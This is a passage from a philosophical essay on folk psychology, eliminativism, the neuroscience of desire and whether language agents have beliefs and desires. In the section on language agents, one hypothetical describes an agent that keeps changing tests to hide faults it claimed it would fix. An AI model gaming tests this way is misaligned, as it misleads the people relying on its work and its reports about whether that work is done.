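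But the questions differed in more than the verb. In the first and fourth experiments, the questions about thinking also included the words "at least on some level". In the fourth, 90% of people chose thinking over imagining, while 63% chose "actually believes". Some of the difference may come from the extra words, since it takes less to think something on some level than to actually believe it.

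Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2025), in *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind*, looked for signs that don't all depend on wording. They give the example of Jane and Jack, who both believe that a Republican will win the next election. Jane has studied the research on American politics and uses her belief to predict what markets will do. Jack believes it because of what his party means to him and because it shows his friends where he stands. Vesga and colleagues expected people to treat the two beliefs differently in three ways:

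- They would more readily describe Jane as believing it with a certain probability, and Jack as simply believing it.
- They would more readily say that Jack decided to believe it, and that Jane decided to form a view about whether it was true.
- They would more often use "thinks" for Jane and "believes" for Jack.

They report that all three signs distinguished the two kinds of belief in studies with 1,843 American adults, even when the content of the belief and the person's certainty stayed the same. Participants also expected the two kinds of believer to have different values and behave differently. These results make it less likely that the difference between "thinks" and "believes" is an artefact of one questionnaire.

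Vesga and colleagues add that if people reliably draw this distinction, there may be two kinds of belief in human minds. That doesn't clearly follow, because we may expect Jack to resist new evidence because we think he has more to lose by changing his mind, not because we think he is in a different kind of state. Similarly, if two people want the same job, one for the money and one for the prestige, we will predict different things about them without supposing that there are two kinds of wanting.

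There is less survey evidence about desire. Vesga and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment in which Heiphetz and colleagues questioned adults and children aged five to ten. Both groups said that two people who disagree about whether germs are big or small can't both be right, but that two people who disagree about which colour is prettiest can be. This fits the usual philosophical view that beliefs can be mistaken and desires can't. But preferring a colour isn't the same as wanting to do something, and the experiment doesn't show what people would say about someone who claims to want something but never tries to get it.

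### If usage is divided

A commonsense functionalist needs to know which platitudes people accept, but these surveys asked for verdicts on particular cases. A verdict is only indirect evidence of a principle, just as a linguist's informant may reject a grammatical sentence because it is long. Lewis said that people might recognise a principle only after someone explained it to them, and nobody explained any principles to the participants. But a philosopher who dismisses every unwelcome result as a slip can no longer claim to be describing how people use the word "belief". The surveys are good evidence that ordinary people give a lot of weight to sincere assertion, and that they usually still ascribe a belief when the person's behaviour conflicts with it.

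If further surveys still find people divided, Lewis could keep only the platitudes that nearly everyone accepts and say that in the disputed cases there is no fact about what the person believes. This would be a small problem for him in Don's case, because he expected everyday psychology not to cover rare conditions. It would be a bigger problem in Juliet's or Tim's case, because prejudice and self-deception are common.

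He could also say that "believe" has two meanings and use his method to define each. One state would have the role of storing information and guiding action, and the other would include endorsement. A speaker could then say without contradiction that in one sense Tim believes Diane is cheating and in the other he doesn't. This is the right course if individual speakers make the distinction. But if some people always ascribe belief based on what a person says, and others always based on what a person does, they have different concepts. A philosopher can describe both but can't call either one "the" everyday concept.

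The experiments with Don can't show which of these possibilities is right, because each participant answered a question about what Don thinks or one about what he believes, but not both. The people who said he thinks Katherine is his wife might have denied that he believes it, or they might have seen no difference. Experimenters could find out by asking the same people both questions and leaving out "on some level" and "actually".

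## What follows if science and everyday psychology disagree

Suppose neuroscientists fully explain why the woman takes her umbrella, and nothing in their explanation looks much like a belief or a desire. Eliminativists would conclude that beliefs and desires don't exist, just as witches don't. Other philosophers would say that beliefs and desires exist but that people were wrong about them, as Ptolemy was wrong about the planets. Others would say that the explanation doesn't contradict everyday psychology, because everyday psychology was never a theory of the brain.

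Eliminativism about belief is quite recent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* traces it to mid-twentieth-century philosophers such as Wilfrid Sellars and W. V. O. Quine, and credits James Cornman with introducing the term "eliminative materialism" in 1968. If the view is true, many everyday explanations of what people do are false. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, give the example of Lincoln, who may have signed the Emancipation Proclamation because he wanted to abolish slavery or because he thought it would weaken the Confederacy. If nobody wants or thinks anything, both explanations are wrong.

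Stich and Ravenscroft divide the position into four claims:

1. "Belief" and "desire" are terms of a commonsense theory of the mind.
2. That theory is seriously mistaken.
3. A mature science of the mind won't mention beliefs or desires.
4. Beliefs and desires don't exist.

Eliminativists often write as though serious mistakes in everyday psychology would show that beliefs and desires don't exist, but they seldom explain why. A theory can be seriously mistaken about things that do exist, as Ptolemy's astronomy was about the planets.

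### Churchland's case

Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, argues that everyday psychology is a theory because it contains laws. One law is that people who fear something want it not to happen. Another is that someone who believes one thing, and believes that a second thing follows from it, will believe the second thing too, unless she is confused or distracted. Churchland compares these laws, which relate beliefs and desires by logic, with the gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature by arithmetic. Any theory can turn out to be false, and he gives three reasons to suspect that everyday psychology is.

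Everyday psychology leaves most of the mind unexplained. Nobody can use beliefs and desires to explain mental illness, sleep, imagination, or how a fielder catches a ball on the run. Churchland thinks learning is the worst case. Babies first have to learn how to form and use beliefs, so learning can't consist only of adding new ones.

Churchland also thinks that everyday psychology has made no progress. People once used it to explain nature, explaining the wind by its anger and the sea by its fury. They have since stopped, but in his view they explain one another hardly any better than Sophocles did.

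Finally, everyday psychology is isolated from the rest of science. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience fit together into one account of human beings, and Churchland sees no sign that beliefs and desires will become part of it. He concludes only that everyday psychology is a serious candidate for elimination.

Horgan and Woodward (1985), in *Folk Psychology is Here to Stay*, answer each point. They argue that we can't know in advance what a theory ought to explain. People expected early theories of optics to cover facts that belong to the physiology of the eye, and this held optics back. Critics of Lavoisier's chemistry complained that it explained how compounds form but not why metals shine. Sleep and ball-catching may likewise have little to do with why people act for reasons. Psychologists have also built theories of memory and learning from concepts much like belief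 and desire, and some of these theories predicted surprising results. One of Horgan and Woodward's examples, cognitive dissonance theory, has done worse in recent replications, which weakens this part of their case.

On the charge that everyday psychology has stagnated, they suggest that people now explain behavior less by fixed character and more by circumstances than they did in Jane Austen's time, and more readily mention unconscious motives. More importantly, a lack of progress is poor evidence that a theory is false. People have known for thousands of years that a rock can shatter a pot and that camels die without water, and nobody thinks these beliefs are probably false because they haven't changed.

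Horgan and Woodward agree with Churchland that neuroscientists will probably never translate everyday psychology into their own terms, but deny that everyday psychology must therefore be false. Donald Davidson had already described an alternative called anomalous monism. On his view, each particular mental event is a brain event, but no laws connect kinds of mental event with kinds of brain event. A woman's belief about rain would be one brain event today and perhaps a quite different one next week. Horgan and Woodward point out that Churchland never mentions this view.

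This reply shows that Churchland's conclusion doesn't follow, but not that beliefs exist. A believer in witches could also say that each witch is some physical thing, even if no laws specify which. Horgan and Woodward still need positive reasons for thinking that some brain events have the causes and effects of beliefs.

### The alchemist and the Taj Mahal

Functionalists think they have such reasons, because they define beliefs by their causes and effects. Churchland argues against this defence with an analogy. Alchemists held that a spirit called mercury made metals shiny and easy to melt. Suppose an alchemist, faced with modern chemistry, had said that being "ensouled by mercury" only meant being in some state that makes a thing reflect light, melt when heated and so on. Chemists could never have refuted him, but alchemy would still have been a terrible theory. Churchland suspects that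 functionalists protect everyday psychology from refutation in the same way.

The story is a weaker objection than he thinks. On the clever alchemist's definition, metals are ensouled by mercury, because they do reflect light and melt. The alchemist's claim is true but useless, since it only renames what everyone could already see. If beliefs are like that, scientists have no use for them, but it doesn't follow that nobody has beliefs. Beliefs also seem more useful than the alchemist's spirits. If we know that the woman believes it will rain, we can also guess what she will say to her sister and whether she will hang out the washing.

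Jackson and Pettit (1990), in *In defence of folk psychology*, accept that everyday psychology is a theory that could be false. It is false of many things, including the Taj Mahal, which has no beliefs because nothing in it connects situations with behaviour in the way the theory describes. But they think the theory covers only how beliefs and desires connect situations with behaviour, which makes it easy to find out whether something satisfies it. We can see that people do, just as we can see that the Taj Mahal doesn't. A completed neuroscience would fully explain why people act as they do, and Jackson and Pettit expect that explanation to include beliefs and desires under other names.

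This is the best reply to Churchland, because it doesn't depend on how much everyday psychology explains or how well it fits with chemistry. But even on their view, behaviour doesn't prove that something has beliefs. Block's machine, with its table of conversations, would talk like someone who has beliefs, and a hollow body that someone else controlled by radio would also behave like a believer. We know people aren't built like that, so these cases hardly matter in practice. The reply faces a more serious problem if ordinary people also make claims about how beliefs are arranged inside a person, since behaviour would be much weaker evidence for those claims.

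### A network with no separate beliefs

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argue in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that science and everyday psychology disagree. They say people take beliefs to be states that have content, that a person can gain or lose one at a time, and that can have an effect on one occasion and none on another. They call this combination of features "propositional modularity".

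They support it with examples. Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, and has forgotten nothing else. Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, both of which she could do at her office. When she goes there, we assume she may have gone because of one desire and not the other. Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, so he infers that the butler is lying. We assume there is a fact about whether he inferred this from what he knows about the hotel, the train or both.

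Many older models of memory fit these assumptions. In a "semantic network", each remembered fact has its own node, which a programmer can delete without changing the others. Ramsey and colleagues instead built a connectionist network, in which simple units pass numbers to one another along connections of varying strength. Their Network A had 16 input units, four "hidden" units in the middle and one output unit. They coded each sentence as a string of 16 ones and zeros. "Dogs have fur" became 11000011 00001111, where the first eight digits stand for dogs and the last eight for having fur.

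They trained the network on ten true sentences, such as "Fish have gills", and six false ones, such as "Cats have fins". A standard learning procedure adjusted the strengths of the connections until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly classified two sentences that were not in the training set, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

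No single part of Network A stores the fact that dogs have fur. Any calculation uses many of the network's connections, and each connection affects its answers about many sentences. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether one stored fact, and not another, affected an answer.

They then trained Network B on the same 16 sentences and one more, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, this would have added one item. But Network B differed from Network A in many places, and none of the differences corresponded to the new fact. Two networks that start from different random settings can end up very different after training on the same sentences, so we can't attribute every difference to the added sentence. But this variation supports another of their points, that countless networks could store the fact that dogs have fur without having anything in common that a connectionist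 could describe. According to everyday psychology, by contrast, everyone who believes that dogs have fur is alike in an important way.

Ramsey and colleagues argue only that if human memory works like this, there is nothing in us for the word "belief" to name. Critics can object that their network is much simpler than human memory, or that it needs retraining to learn a new fact, while Henry can learn where the keys are from one remark. These objections don't refute the conditional claim. If they show that human memory works differently, the argument doesn't apply to us.

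Other objections are about what is in the network. It might contain a hidden code in which each fact has its own separate state. Ramsey and colleagues admit that discovering such a code would seriously undermine their argument, but think it is up to the critic to find it. Another suggestion is that the belief that dogs have fur is the pattern of activity in the four hidden units when the network receives that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues reply that this pattern lasts only as long as the input, whereas you have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, probably without thinking about it today. Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested that the belief might instead be the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues answer that all these dispositions depend on the same connections, so one can't be active while another is idle.

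The philosopher Andy Clark proposed a test for which belief is active. By this test, a belief caused an action if the person wouldn't have acted without it. Stich objects in *Do True Believers Exist?* that this gives the wrong result for Clouseau. Suppose Clouseau used only his belief about the train to infer that the butler was lying. If he hadn't known about the train, he might have remembered the hotel and drawn the same conclusion. The belief about the train was then the cause, even though he would have reached the conclusion without it.

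Ramsey and colleagues reject two of these suggestions separately, but we can combine them. Clouseau's lasting beliefs could be dispositions to produce patterns of activation, and a belief could be active when its pattern occurs. A network larger than theirs could pass through a series of patterns, one for the train and then one for the butler's lie, without producing the pattern for the hotel. Clouseau would then have reasoned from his belief about the train and not from his belief about the hotel, though the same connections store both. Network A can't do this because it gives a single answer to a single input, but people think of one thing after another.

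### Whether everyday psychology says anything about storage

The argument also depends on whether ordinary people believe in separate stores. Lewis thought they have no view on the matter. Bogdan (2015) describes everyday psychology as a social practice that helps people share and use information from and about one another. He denies that it is a theory of the mind or that it commits people to any particular mental architecture.

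Alice's case makes it hard to accept this entirely. Her research assistant may well ask whether she came to see him or just to use her computer, and he would be puzzled to hear that the question had no answer. In expecting an answer, he seems to be making a claim about causes, but a much weaker one than propositional modularity. He assumes that one of Alice's desires can cause her to act on a day when another doesn't, but he needn't assume that each desire has its own place in her brain, or that surgeons could remove it and leave the rest.

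*Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* (1995) points out that everyday psychology isn't false merely because cognitive scientists fail to vindicate it. Physicists have no laws about chairs either, but that is no reason to doubt that chairs exist. This comparison works against Churchland's complaint that everyday psychology is isolated from the sciences. It doesn't help if scientists contradict everyday psychology rather than ignore it, as physicists would contradict someone who said that chairs had no gaps between their smallest parts.

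Stich and Ravenscroft add that "folk psychology" can mean the theory implicit in how we talk about the mind, or whatever is in our heads that lets us predict one another. If the latter turns out to be something like a skill, it contains no claims for eliminativists to call false. But some of what people say about the mind could still be false. The assistant, for example, made a claim when he said that Alice had come to see him, whatever skill he used to work it out.

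### From a false theory to no beliefs

Even if eliminativists are right that much of what people think about beliefs is false, they still have to explain why we should conclude that there are no beliefs, rather than that beliefs are different from what we thought. Ramsey and colleagues admitted in 1990 that philosophers of science had no general rule for deciding this. They proposed asking whether anything in the new theory is similar enough to the states described by the old one, and accepted that the answer would be a "judgment call".

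Stich had argued for eliminativism himself, but soon came to think that this gap was a serious problem. The missing step seemed to require a theory of reference, an account of what makes a word stand for something. His example is phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought things give off when they burn. Things actually burn by combining with oxygen from the air.

On a description theory, a word refers to whatever fits most of what its users say about it. Nothing fits most of what the chemists said about phlogiston, so phlogiston does not exist. On a causal theory like Strawman's, the word refers to what the chemists were in fact dealing with, and Stich points out that we could then say they had been talking about oxygen. Phlogiston would then exist, and the chemists would have made many mistakes about it.

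Whether we should still say that beliefs exist depends on the same choice between theories of reference. If enough of our platitudes about belief are false, a description theorist will say that there are no beliefs. William Lycan, who favours a causal theory, expects "belief" to refer to some information-bearing inner state that may have few of the features people ascribe to it. He is therefore ready to give up large parts of common sense about belief without denying that beliefs exist.

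Each theory goes wrong if we apply it without limits. If a few false descriptions are enough to make a word refer to nothing, then almost nothing scientists now talk about exists, since every current theory probably contains errors. But if a word can still refer however many of the descriptions are false, it is hard to see how we could ever discover that something doesn't exist. In 1990 Stich and his co-authors thought the right theory must lie somewhere in between. A year later Stich thought there was no right theory for such cases, and so very likely no fact about whether eliminativism is true.

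Stich developed the argument in *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996). A theory of reference might describe our intuitions about what words refer to, but those intuitions are unclear in exactly the cases that matter. Or it might identify a relation between words and things that scientists find useful, but several relations could be useful. These would give the same answer for "chair" but different answers for "phlogiston", and nothing would determine which was the real relation of reference. Stich also doubted that scientists had followed any rule in keeping some old terms and dropping others, and he thought the outcome sometimes depended on personalities and politics.

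Stich avoided this result, according to Jackson (2009) in *Eliminativism and the Theory of Reference*, by rejecting the step that brought in the theory of reference. Whether there are beliefs is a question about people, not about the word "belief". Nobody needed a theory of reference to stop believing in witches, since it was enough to notice that no women had the powers that people had feared.

This is right about witches, but it doesn't settle harder cases. If neuroscientists describe a state that does half of what we expect of beliefs, we have to decide whether to call it one, which again raises questions about the word "belief". Lewis's rule that a state must fit its role well enough is vague, so he would agree with Stich about the hard cases, but the vagueness doesn't make most cases less clear. If a state did nearly everything we expect of a belief, we shouldn't need a theory of reference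 to call it one.

### Wanting without liking

Desire is a real example of this kind of conflict. People usually expect someone who wants something to try to get it, and to enjoy it once she has it. One of the everyday laws Churchland lists is that a person who hopes that something is so, and finds that it is, will be pleased. But neuroscientists have found that trying to get something and enjoying it depend partly on different brain systems.

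Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson reported the best-known evidence in *What Is the Role of Dopamine in Reward?* (1998). They used a toxin to destroy up to 99% of the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in two regions of rats' brains. Rats with so little dopamine starve beside their food unless someone feeds them through a tube. Many researchers had taken dopamine to be the brain's pleasure chemical, which would explain why the rats don't eat, since they would no longer enjoy food.

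Berridge and Robinson tested that explanation by putting drops of liquid into the rats' mouths and watching their faces. Normal rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste bitter quinine. The depleted rats did the same. They could also learn to dislike a taste after the experimenters paired it with illness. So they seemed to like sugar as much as ever, although they wouldn't cross a cage to get it. In later experiments, mice with unusually high levels of dopamine worked harder for sweet food but showed no sign of liking it more.

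In a 2013 experiment, Mike Robinson and Berridge found that rats can want something before they have ever liked it. Whenever a lever appeared, the rats received a squirt of liquid as salty as the Dead Sea, and they soon learned to shrink from the lever. The experimenters then gave them drugs that made their bodies crave salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed to it and nibbled it, though the salt that came with it had never tasted pleasant to them.

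These results contradict the view that wanting something is just expecting to enjoy it. They conflict less with everyday psychology, because people already know that a smoker may crave cigarettes he no longer enjoys. The platitude that people are typically pleased to get what they want is still true of healthy rats and healthy people. Berridge and Robinson also put "wanting" in quotation marks because they use the word in a narrower sense than the everyday one, to mean a pull towards a reward, often set off by a sight or smell. Someone who plans to repaint her kitchen next spring wants to do so in the ordinary sense, but she may feel no such pull.

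### Desire as a reward system

In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), the philosopher Timothy Schroeder uses neuroscience to define desire. He thinks desire has three "faces": it moves us to act, it makes us feel pleasure or displeasure, and it determines what counts as a reward for us. Most philosophers have defined desire by action or pleasure, but Schroeder defines it by reward. On his theory, to want something for its own sake is to represent it in a way that provides input to the brain's reward system, which then strengthens whatever habits and associations were active at the time. He treats action and pleasure as common effects of desire that don't define it, just as wetness and transparency are common features of water.

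One argument for this is that people want things they can't act on. A football fan at home, for example, wants his team to win. Galen Strawson went further and imagined "weather watchers", creatures rooted to the ground who care a great deal about the weather but have no capacity to act. If they are possible, a disposition to act isn't essential to desire. Schroeder adds that action and pleasure can both be traced to the reward system in the human brain, so it is reasonable to take that system as what they have in common.

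The evidence for the system comes largely from Wolfram Schultz's recordings of dopamine cells in monkeys. The cells fired when a monkey received juice it hadn't expected. After the monkey learned that a light came before the juice, the cells fired at the light instead, and paused if the juice didn't come. A signal for teaching an animal what to repeat should behave in just this way.

Berridge and Robinson's findings in rats are a problem for Schroeder. If animals can learn new likes and dislikes with almost no dopamine, the dopamine system may be more important for getting animals to act than for helping them learn, which would favour an account of desire based on action. But in 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues got rats to learn about a cue they would otherwise have ignored by activating the rats' dopamine cells at the right moment. Dopamine probably contributes to both learning and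 action. If so, we can't tell from neuroscience alone which of these roles is desire.

A commonsense functionalist has a simpler objection. We can imagine a creature that looks for food, is delighted to find it and is miserable without it, but was born with all its habits and never learns anything from reward. Schroeder has to say that this creature wants nothing. He can compare its state to the liquid on Twin Earth that looks like water but isn't, but most people would surely say that the creature wants food. Whether his theory describes desire or replaces it depends, again, on whether the word "desire", like "water", refers to an underlying kind that science discovers.

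### Brains that only predict

Some neuroscientists hold predictive-processing theories, which seem to leave out desire. According to these theories, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce its prediction errors. It can do so by correcting a prediction, which is perception, or by changing the world to fit the prediction, which is action. To raise your arm, for example, your brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm, and your reflexes make the prediction come true. In *Whatever Next?* (2013), Clark called the result a "desert landscape", in which expectations replace goals, rewards and perhaps even desires.

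The obvious objection is that a creature that wanted only to avoid surprises could sit in a dark, quiet room until it starved. Defenders of the theory answer that living things expect to be fed and warm, so the dark room would soon surprise them. But an expectation that makes you look for food, and that you keep even when you find none, seems a lot like a desire.

Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) make this reply in detail in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*. They separate models of how the body carries out a movement from models of how an agent decides what to do. The models of movement contain no desires, but ordinary people don't think we have a desire for every muscle twitch. The models of decision contain a set of probabilities called "prior preferences". These determine which outcomes the agent seeks and how strongly, so Smith and colleagues identify them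 with desires, even though mathematically they look like predictions about what the agent will experience. In their simulations, an agent leaves a dark room for different reasons, depending on how the modeller sets these probabilities.

An invented example shows how such numbers work. Let p be the preferred probability of each outcome, and q the probability the agent expects if she chooses a certain action. One important part of what the agent minimises is the "risk", which measures how far the two are apart:

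risk = Σ q log₂(q / p)

Suppose the woman's preferences are 0.9 for staying dry and 0.1 for getting wet.

| Action | Chance of staying dry | Chance of getting wet | Risk in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Leave it at home | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Take a taxi | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

She takes the umbrella rather than leave it, as anyone would predict from her wish to stay dry. But in the model she also chooses the umbrella over a free taxi that would certainly keep her dry, because the umbrella comes closer to getting her wet one time in ten. If we change her preference for staying dry to 0.999, she takes the taxi. So the numbers measure something like the strength of a desire, as Smith and colleagues say, but they don't work exactly like the utilities of ordinary decision theory.

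Smith and colleagues are right that these models don't eliminate desire. A quantity plays much of the everyday role of desire, whatever it is called, if it explains why the agent seeks one outcome rather than another and doesn't change just because she fails to get that outcome. Their reply would fail only if the same states also served as ordinary predictions. In that case, the woman would stop wanting to be dry as soon as the forecast convinced her that she would get wet.

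### What would count as a real conflict

Psychologists still use the words "belief" and "desire", but this may not show that everyday psychology has survived. Hochstein argues in *When does 'Folk Psychology' Count as Folk Psychological?* that the words may no longer mean the same thing. Some critics complain that researchers who say a bird "wanted food and believed" that copying another bird would get it are still doing folk psychology. Hochstein replies that by this reasoning physicists are doing folk physics, because they took the words "time" and "space" from everyday speech. Physicists changed the concept of time when they found that two events may be simultaneous for one observer and not for another. He thinks psychologists have likewise changed the concepts of belief and intention by tying them to experiments.

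Hochstein's example is the theory of planned behaviour, which social psychologists use to predict what people will do. It includes beliefs and intentions, but also social norms and how much control people think they have. Hochstein says that ordinary people predict behaviour more directly from beliefs and desires. The contrast may be smaller than he suggests, since anyone might say that a man will go to the wedding because his family expects it, or that he won't try to stop smoking because he thinks he can't. But Hochstein is right about his main point, that we can't tell whether everyday psychology was right just from whether a successful theory uses the word "belief".

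Science and everyday psychology really conflict only when a finding contradicts a claim that ordinary people make. Psychologists have found some such contradictions. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. The shoppers said they had chosen on quality, and when the experimenters asked whether position had mattered, nearly all of them denied it. This counts against the platitude that people know why they make their choices. It doesn't count against the existence of beliefs, since the natural description of the result is that the shoppers had a false belief about their own choice.

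Only a different kind of finding would show that there are no beliefs. Suppose the sight of clouds makes the woman take her umbrella through one mechanism, bring in the washing through a second and warn her sister through a third, and that nothing inside her links the three. Then it would be wrong to explain all three actions by one belief, as everyday psychology does. Similarly, Horgan and Woodward say that everyday psychology would be false if an extreme form of behaviourism, like B. F. Skinner's, turned out to be the correct psychology.

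We already have good evidence against this. If someone tells the woman that she misread the date and the forecast was for yesterday, she will put back the umbrella, leave the washing out and stop worrying about her sister. One sentence changes all three at once, including in combinations she has never met before, which is very hard to explain unless they share a cause that carries the information about rain. Neuroscientists may find that this cause is spread over millions of cells, and that the same cells help store what she knows about dogs and fish. That would refute a theory about how the brain stores beliefs, but she would still have put back the umbrella because she no longer believed that it would rain.

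## What each standard says about language models

Suppose a programmer asks a language agent to find out why a booking website sometimes charges customers twice. The agent is a current language model with a terminal for running programs and a file for notes. It works for five hours. It writes a plan, reads the server's logs, writes a note that the fault is probably in the payment module, and starts to rewrite that module. In the third hour, the programmer mentions that the logs came from an old server. The agent deletes the note, undoes its changes, and removes a sentence about the payment module from its draft report.

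After one remark about the forecast, the woman put back her umbrella and left the washing out, and we naturally explained this by saying that she no longer believed it would rain. The agent behaved in much the same way, and it is just as natural to say that it no longer believes the fault is in the payment module and still wants to stop the double charges. Having such a belief is different from being conscious, in the sense that there is something it is like to be the agent. Whether the agent literally has the belief depends on what we require of an analysis of belief.

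### Notes that work like beliefs

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that language agents can have beliefs and desires according to almost every theory they consider. Their main example is a group of agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 around gpt3.5-turbo, a model several generations older than today's. The agents lived in a simulated town called Smallville, and each had a written backstory with a job, relationships and goals. A program recorded each agent's observations in a text file. The language model then picked out the memories that mattered, drew general conclusions from them and wrote a plan for the day, which it could revise as things happened. One agent, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, asked what they would like to do there and worked their answers into its plans.

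Lewis holds that beliefs and desires are whatever states do most of what beliefs and desires do according to everyday psychology. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that designers of language agents want the sentences in the agents' files to do these things, so it seems to follow almost directly from Lewis's view that the agents have beliefs and desires.

But for Lewis only causes and effects count, so a file that a programmer designed and named "beliefs" doesn't hold beliefs if nothing in it affects what the system does. The party planner passes this test, because its goal led to the invitations. The note about the payment module is less clear, because the programmer's remark may have changed the agent's work directly, in which case the note was only a record. To find out, someone could secretly change "payment module" to "calendar module" in the file and see whether the agent starts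 rewriting the calendar.

The note's location outside the model matters less. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a man called Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and relies on a notebook, believes that a museum is on 53rd Street even before he looks it up. The notebook does for him what memory does for other people. A philosopher who defines belief by its role has little reason to reject their argument.

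The bigger problem is that the files contain only a small part of what the agent seems to believe. It acts as if it knew how to read the programming language and that customers shouldn't pay twice, but neither is written in the files. That information is in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusted, and nobody designed those to fit our platitudes. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that the agents' language of thought is English, but that is true of the files at most. For everything else, a commonsense functionalist has to argue from how the agent behaves, as we do with people.

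We need similar care when attributing desires to an agent. If an agent wrote that it would fix certain faults but kept changing the tests to hide them, its written goal would no longer play the role of a desire closely enough to count as one. We should then say that the agent wants the tests to pass.

Language models less clearly count as believers under Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism, because it holds that a believer is also disposed to feel certain things. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that an agent that felt nothing could at best be a borderline case.

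### What people say about chatbots

We could ask ordinary people instead of applying Lewis's theory. *Three Frameworks for AI Mentality* (Shevlin 2026) summarises two surveys. In a 2024 study, Colombatto and Fleming asked people how probable it was that ChatGPT had conscious experiences, and about two-thirds gave an answer above zero. In 2025 the Collective Intelligence Project surveyed more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, and roughly a third said they had at some point believed that their chatbot was sentient or conscious. Gradual changes in the chatbot's tone, or questions it asked unprompted, seemed to persuade them more than expressions of sympathy did. Arabic speakers were much more sceptical, and southern Europeans were more open to the idea.

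Neither result is much evidence about whether people think language models have beliefs. Colombatto and Fleming's two-thirds would include someone who thought there was only a one in a hundred chance that ChatGPT was conscious. Both surveys were also about consciousness, and people may well think ChatGPT knows the capital of France without thinking it feels anything. Nor do people apply every mental term to machines. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2025) cites research in which the public broadly answered no to that question.

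The way people talk is weak evidence too. Shevlin distinguishes "ironic" ascriptions, like those we make to characters in a novel, from ones we would stand by if asked, and he suspects that many users don't know which kind they are making. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, add that grammar encourages such ascriptions. In "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb suggests a speaker.

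In the experiments about Don, people relied mainly on what he sincerely said. But a chatbot's sincerity is in doubt. Experimenters could learn more by putting an AI agent in Don's place, having it write one thing and do another, and asking people what it believes.

### Human laws and inner representations

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are less confident about psychofunctionalism, because language agents are built so differently from people that a psychofunctionalist may refuse to grant them beliefs. If she refuses for that reason alone, she has to accept the chauvinism that Block objected to. To avoid that, she has to say which psychological laws define belief and then check whether they hold for the agent.

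The agent does badly on Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's list of laws. We have no evidence that it was uncomfortable when it learned that its note was wrong. The note also didn't grow stronger while the agent left it alone, because it was a line in a file and the model's weights normally stay fixed while the agent works. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) uses the law about discomfort as an example of how hard it is to decide which human features are essential to belief, the same problem that Block's Martians raised.

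A psychofunctionalist who keeps only the more general laws will still want to find inner states with content. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, collect five conditions that philosophers have placed on mental representation, and argue that language models meet all of them:

1. Inner states carry information about the world. In 2023 Li and colleagues trained a model called Othello-GPT on nothing but lists of moves in the board game Othello. From its inner activity they could tell whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.
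2. These states affect what the system does. When the experimenters altered the activity that stood for a square, the model predicted moves that suited the altered board.
3. The states take part in something like ordinary reasoning. Musker and Pavlick asked GPT-4 whether various objects counted as mops or pencils. As with human subjects, its answers depended more on what an object was like and how someone used it than on what its maker intended.
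4. The states are related to one another as the things they represent are. After seeing a few numerical codes for reds, GPT-3 could work out codes for blues.
5. A selective process gave the states their function. Training keeps settings that predict text well, much as natural selection keeps traits that help animals to survive.

The evidence for the causal condition is especially good because the experimenters changed the inner states rather than only observing them. But Othello-GPT wasn't trained on English, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 are old models. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite 2025 work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, which activated possible rhymes before writing the line of verse that led up to them. It is reasonable to expect inner representations in the newer model repairing the website, but these experiments didn't test that model.

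Some findings point the other way. Othello-GPT may choose its moves using thousands of separate rules of thumb, and GPT-4o failed simple variants of a logic puzzle about what people know. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that the conditions can be met to different degrees, and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them slightly.

A representation counts as a belief only if it guides what the system does. A model trained on flat-earthers' websites may therefore represent a flat earth without believing that the earth is flat.

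### New names for new things

Interpretationists ask only whether beliefs and desires explain an agent's behaviour well, so they don't need to look inside the agent. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) say in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that a good explanation is accurate, makes predictions in a wide range of circumstances, and is easy to use. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground predicts nothing, because we have no independent way to tell when an apple wants this.

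Lederman and Mahowald begin their case that language models have such states with a rival view. The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written. A photocopied page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare only because its author did. Lederman and Mahowald first defend this comparison against the objection that models write new sentences. A simple program could take "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and swap in another name from its data. "Plato was born in 1564" would be new and false, but still meaningful, because the program took both the words and the way they fit together from human writers. Whole pages written by a language model might get their meaning in a similar way.

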